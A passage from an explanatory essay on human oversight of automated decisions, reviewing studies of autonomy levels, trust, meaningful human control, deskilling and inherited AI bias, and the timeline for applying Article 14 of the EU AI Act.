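| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
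| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| How effective participants found it (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Performance, stress and workload were significantly better under consent and veto than at the two lower levels. Advice was hardly better than detection alone, apparently because participants still had to study each picture and enter an answer; one said it "still feels like manual".

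Consent and veto look about equally good in these averages, but under veto participants corrected the fewest mislabelled targets and found the fewest of the missed ones, although many said that veto gave them more time to scan the drones' cameras. Rebensky and colleagues suspect complacency and recommend consent for this kind of task. The uncorrected mistakes are the main evidence for their recommendation, since the differences in wrong routes involve only a handful of people.

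### Why trust is a poor guide to how much to hand over

Participants' trust in the drones did not differ significantly between the levels. They took more photographs themselves under advice and consent. The researchers counted this as a sign of distrust, but people with time to spare may take extra photographs whatever they think of the drones.

Trust was similar at every level, as it would be if it were well calibrated, because the drones were equally reliable throughout. But the arrangements differed in how many mistakes got through. Suppose a program makes 8 mistakes in 100 decisions, and an official catches four of them under consent and two under veto. In both cases the official can know that the program is right 92 per cent of the time, but four people suffer under consent and six under veto. How much to hand over depends on how many mistakes somebody will catch in time and how much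 harm the rest will do, and a trust rating measures neither. For this reason, Rebensky and colleagues suggest that consent may suit reconnaissance while advice may suit missile strikes.

Other research has found that autonomy does affect trust. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites a review of 24 studies in which people trusted agents more when the agents were more autonomous. If that is the usual pattern, trust is an even worse guide to how much autonomy a machine should have. A department might give its program more power because staff trusted it, find that staff then trusted it more, and so give it still more power, although the program had not improved. However, Park and colleagues' participants refused AI advisers more often when the advisers would act for them. That reluctance may be sensible, because they would lose the chance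 to catch a mistake.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments took up the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate about autonomous weapons. Many feared that nobody could answer for a war crime if a machine had chosen the target. There is no agreed definition, but one influential account, which the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published in 2018, sets two conditions. As van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, summarise them, they are:

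- **Tracking.** The system can always respond to people's moral reasons, however much machinery lies between those people and the effects of what the system does.
- **Tracing.** One can trace what the system does to at least one person, among those who designed it or interact with it, who has a proper moral understanding of it.

The system here includes the people who work with the machine. Suppose the department decides that parents of newborn babies should never have to wait for an advance. Tracking fails if the program still delays them because it has no information about children, and officials have no authority to pay them anyway. Tracing fails if none of the people who contribute to the refusals understands what they are based on. For example, the engineer who set the threshold may have meant a flag as a reason to look at the file, while the manager believes that it proves fraud and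 the official signs whatever comes up.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision. A program that pays simple requests automatically can be under meaningful human control if the department understands which requests it pays and can change the rule. An official who confirms forty refusals a day without reading the files could stop any of them, but the refusals do not depend on any reason the official has considered. A machine's level on the scale is therefore a poor guide to whether people meaningfully control it.

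A difficulty with the account is that people's reasons conflict. The minister may want to save money, the official to be fair and the claimant to eat. A program could track a minister's wish to discourage foreigners from claiming, and the minister could fully understand what it was doing. We would have to say either that this counts as meaningful control or that a "proper" moral understanding excludes such a wish. If it counts, we can use the conditions to decide whom to hold responsible, but not whether the result is acceptable. If the wish is excluded, somebody must first decide which reasons are good enough, and people disagree about that.

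### Hospital triage in three team designs

Van der Waa and colleagues also asked how much control people feel they have. In a simulated pandemic, seven healthcare professionals sent each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. Patients got worse while they waited, and the simulation was much like the one in van den Bosch and colleagues' later study. The professionals first worked alone and then with an AI in three designs, always in the same order, and the researchers interviewed them about each.

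In the first design, professionals made the decisions with advice from an AI. They felt responsible for the patients and in control of the decisions. But when the advice differed from their own judgment, many took this as a sign that they should change their minds. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". The researchers had built the advice from the choices of ten people without medical expertise.

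In the second design, the AI handled routine patients and left the difficult choices to the professional, who could take any patient back. Most professionals liked the speed and the power to overrule, but five found it hard to keep an overview. They felt they had to watch the AI's patients as well as their own, because the AI might send a patient to the last intensive care bed. The average rating for feeling responsible was 4.16 out of 5, compared with 4.58 in the first design.

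In the third design, the AI decided about everyone, using values that the professionals had stated in a questionnaire. They could watch and ask for explanations, but they could intervene only by revising those values for a later session. All of them were uncomfortable with this, and they did not feel responsible for the AI's decisions. One said, "I do not feel part of a team".

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel less control and less responsibility when the consequences of their choices take longer to appear. Reassigning a patient had an immediate effect, whereas filling in a questionnaire affected patients much later. This is plausible, but people also couldn't overrule the AI in the third design, which may explain the discomfort instead. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could let people overrule the AI after a delay, or let them change their stated values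 mid-session and see the effect at once.

None of the professionals felt that the questionnaire gave them control, although their answers could decide where a patient went. The AI gave each patient between 1 and 3 points for symptom severity, then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each of up to four stated preferences, such as putting parents first. A score of at least 2.5 meant intensive care, and a lower score of at least 1.5 meant a ward. One preference alone could not change where a patient went, but several could. A patient with average symptoms started at 2. They qualified for intensive care if two preferences were in their favour and none against, and were sent home if three were against and none in their favour.

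In the first design, by contrast, the professionals felt in charge while often deferring to the opinions of ten amateurs. Van den Bosch and colleagues' participants, who had no medical training, did not report significantly less control when the AI decided about everyone. Seven interviews are too few to show which result is typical, but they suggest a practical problem, because people who don't feel responsible for a machine's decisions have less reason to supervise it.

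### How supervision wears away skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires more skill than routine work, but the operator gets less practice because the machine does that work. The first people to supervise a new system can draw on their experience of doing the job by hand, which their successors lack.

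*AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, points out that each act of delegation may be reasonable and efficient, yet together they erode the skill. Similarly, an official who lets the program check payslips on one busy Monday loses nothing, but after three years of doing this on busy Mondays, the official may no longer recognise a forged payslip.

This affects the official's autonomy as well as their usefulness. An official who can't tell a forged payslip from a genuine one can't examine the program's reason for a refusal, and so can't make that reason their own. Hills has the same worry about moral deference.

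### Repeating a machine's errors after it has gone

People may also learn to repeat a machine's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants looked at images of tissue samples with dark and light cells. Some had learned that a sample with more dark cells was positive and one with more light cells was negative, and others had learned the reverse. For some participants, each image came with a label from a supposed AI. The label was always wrong for samples with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light cells, and right for all others.

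The task was easy, and people working alone seldom got these samples wrong. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those helped by the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The next two experiments, with about 200 people each, had a second phase in which some participants lost or gained the AI's help. The table shows how often participants misclassified the samples on which the AI was wrong.

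| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2: with the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3: with the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3: alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. They also tended to follow its bias on new samples that had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and so no right answer. Practising alone first did not protect people, since that group's errors rose from 7 to 37 per cent when they began working with the AI. In the third experiment, 81 per cent of participants noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations, but noticing them was not enough to protect them.

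Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. Participants may have learned a wrong rule from the labels, which they may keep until somebody corrects them. Or they may have stopped looking carefully and needed time to start again, in which case they will recover, as participants in the second experiment partly did. The experiments lasted only one session and used students and online volunteers, so they can't show how long the effect lasts or whether experienced doctors would resist it.

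If the effect does occur at work, switching off a biased program will not restore people's earlier judgement. Officials who had spent a year using a program that was too suspicious of foreign claimants might go on suspecting them, and would believe the suspicion came from their own experience. They would then be poor judges of whether the replacement program was fair.

### Evidence on loss of skill

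To show that a machine has made people less skilled, one has to know how good they would have been without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) builds this into a definition. Take people who have used an algorithm repeatedly up to time t. Let A be the average quality of the decisions they would make at that time without it, and B the average quality they would have reached if they had never used it. The skilling effect is then

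λ(t) = A − B.

A negative value means that using the algorithm has made people worse at deciding alone, and a positive value means they have learned from it.

Randomised experiments can estimate this difference because the machine is assigned at random. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first two, some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of fraction problems. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

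In the first experiment, participants who had been given the AI solved 57 per cent of the final problems, and the others solved 74 per cent. This exaggerates the effect, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion with the AI's help. In the second experiment, the researchers selected participants using a test taken before the AI was available. The AI group then solved 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent, so the difference was smaller, with λ at about −6 percentage points. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance.

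How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it:

| Second experiment | Participants | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked the AI for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had the AI but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had the AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People in these groups chose how to work, so the comparison is not a fair test. People who had the AI but ignored it did better than people who never had it, although both groups had worked through the problems unaided. That difference must come from chance or from the kind of person who turns down help. Those who asked for answers may have done poorly partly for a similar reason, even though the groups had started out about equally good. Liu and colleagues also paid everyone the same regardless of how many problems they solved,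 so nobody had much reason to persist. The session lasted only 15 minutes, so it shows that people missed some practice but doesn't show that they lost a skill they already had.

Other studies from 2026 support the same conclusion. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used an AI more on logic puzzles when its help was cheaper, and those who asked for help did worse after it was removed. Their later skill depended more on how much they had kept reasoning on their own than on how often they had asked for help. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 novice programmers worked with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used it passively, and they were not significantly faster.

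Evidence about experienced professionals is weaker. The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), followed doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for growths called adenomas. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that there were only nineteen doctors, and that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. The study also compared the doctors with their own earlier results instead of with similar doctors who had never used AI, so the six-point fall is a reason to run a better study but not an estimate of λ.

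People may defer to AI more as they use it more. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people's problem-solving in three waves. The share who regarded AI as a normal tool for regular work rose from 19 to 65 per cent, and by the last wave 74 per cent consulted it on difficult problems. Only 59 per cent were confident that they could check its answers to the most complex ones. The study interprets its results as erosion of skill, but people's confidence is not a direct measure of their skill. They may have become more modest after seeing how hard the answers were to check, and they may have used AI more because it had improved.

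Losing a skill doesn't always reduce a person's autonomy. Few people feel less free because they use a calculator for long division. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that research on earlier technologies gives reason to doubt the gloomier predictions. The loss is more serious if the person is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, or if the skill is judgement.

Practice can prevent some of the loss of skill, but it may harm other people. A doctor who works without AI to stay sharp might miss a growth that the AI would have found. It is safer for the doctor to examine a recording first and then compare notes with the AI. In the benefits office, officials could decide every tenth request before seeing whether the program had flagged it, then check the flag before the decision took effect. The design of the machine can help too. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people left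 less of the thinking to an AI assistant when feedback prompted them to think about how they were using it. It also cites earlier work in which assistants that withheld the answer prevented the loss of performance, though people who used them did no better than those who had worked without AI.

### Oversight by someone who cannot judge

The usual argument for human oversight is that people have knowledge that a machine lacks. An official may realise that a claimant has two addresses because a flood destroyed their first home. The official can listen to the claimant, and can stop the program if it flags twice as many people as it did the day before. A claimant may reasonably want a refusal to come from someone who has considered their case and can explain the decision.

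These benefits depend on what the person can do. Suppose a program refuses 100 requests and ten of the refusals are wrong. An official who cannot tell which ones, but feels obliged to overrule some, reverses ten at random. On average this corrects one mistake and creates nine new ones, leaving 18 wrong decisions instead of ten. An official who overrules nothing leaves all ten mistakes in place and signs the decisions, which suggests to everyone else that somebody has checked them. Such apparent control can do more harm than having none, because the department may feel that it need not look for errors itself, and the official may get the blame without having had control.

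The problem gets worse as machines improve, because the overseer sees fewer mistakes to learn from. One expert in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is not always clear how a model reached its result.

The objection is strong against putting an unprepared person at the end of the process, but weaker against oversight in general. Someone who cannot assess an individual decision may still be able to investigate a random sample thoroughly, hear appeals using fresh evidence, or limit what the machine may do. A department could let the program approve claims but not refuse them by itself, so that its mistakes would cost the department money rather than deny honest claimants theirs. If no form of oversight can catch a program's serious errors in time,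 that is a reason not to use the program for the task, rather than a reason to drop the oversight.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers many uses in areas such as employment, policing and public benefits. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

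Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires providers to supply the system so that overseers can "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on its output automatically or too much. The experiments suggest that awareness does little by itself. Rebensky and colleagues' participants knew that the drones made mistakes and still missed many of them, and most of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed the AI's errors in an experiment where those errors spread to participants' own decisions. A warning on the screen might satisfy this clause without preventing any wrong refusals. The broader requirement of *effective* oversight is stricter, and a court or regulator could reasonably hold that a warning nobody acts on falls short of it.

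None of this is binding yet. The main rules on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date:

| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as decisions about public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

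Systems in use before these dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act does not bind a British department like DWP when it deals with claimants in Britain. A Dutch benefits office with a similar program might not have to comply for more than three years.

The delay is partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Oversight is especially hard to standardise. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with it, since it is easier for an inspector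 to check that a stop button works than that somebody will press it at the right time.

Testing the person and the program together would come closer to showing whether officials have real control. A department could slip files with known answers into its officials' queues, some flagged correctly and some falsely, while making sure that no real claimant's money depended on them. An official who overruled eight of ten false flags and one of ten correct ones would be exercising real control. An official who overruled two of each would not, even if they had read every warning about automation bias. The department would then know to change the training, the workload or the program.
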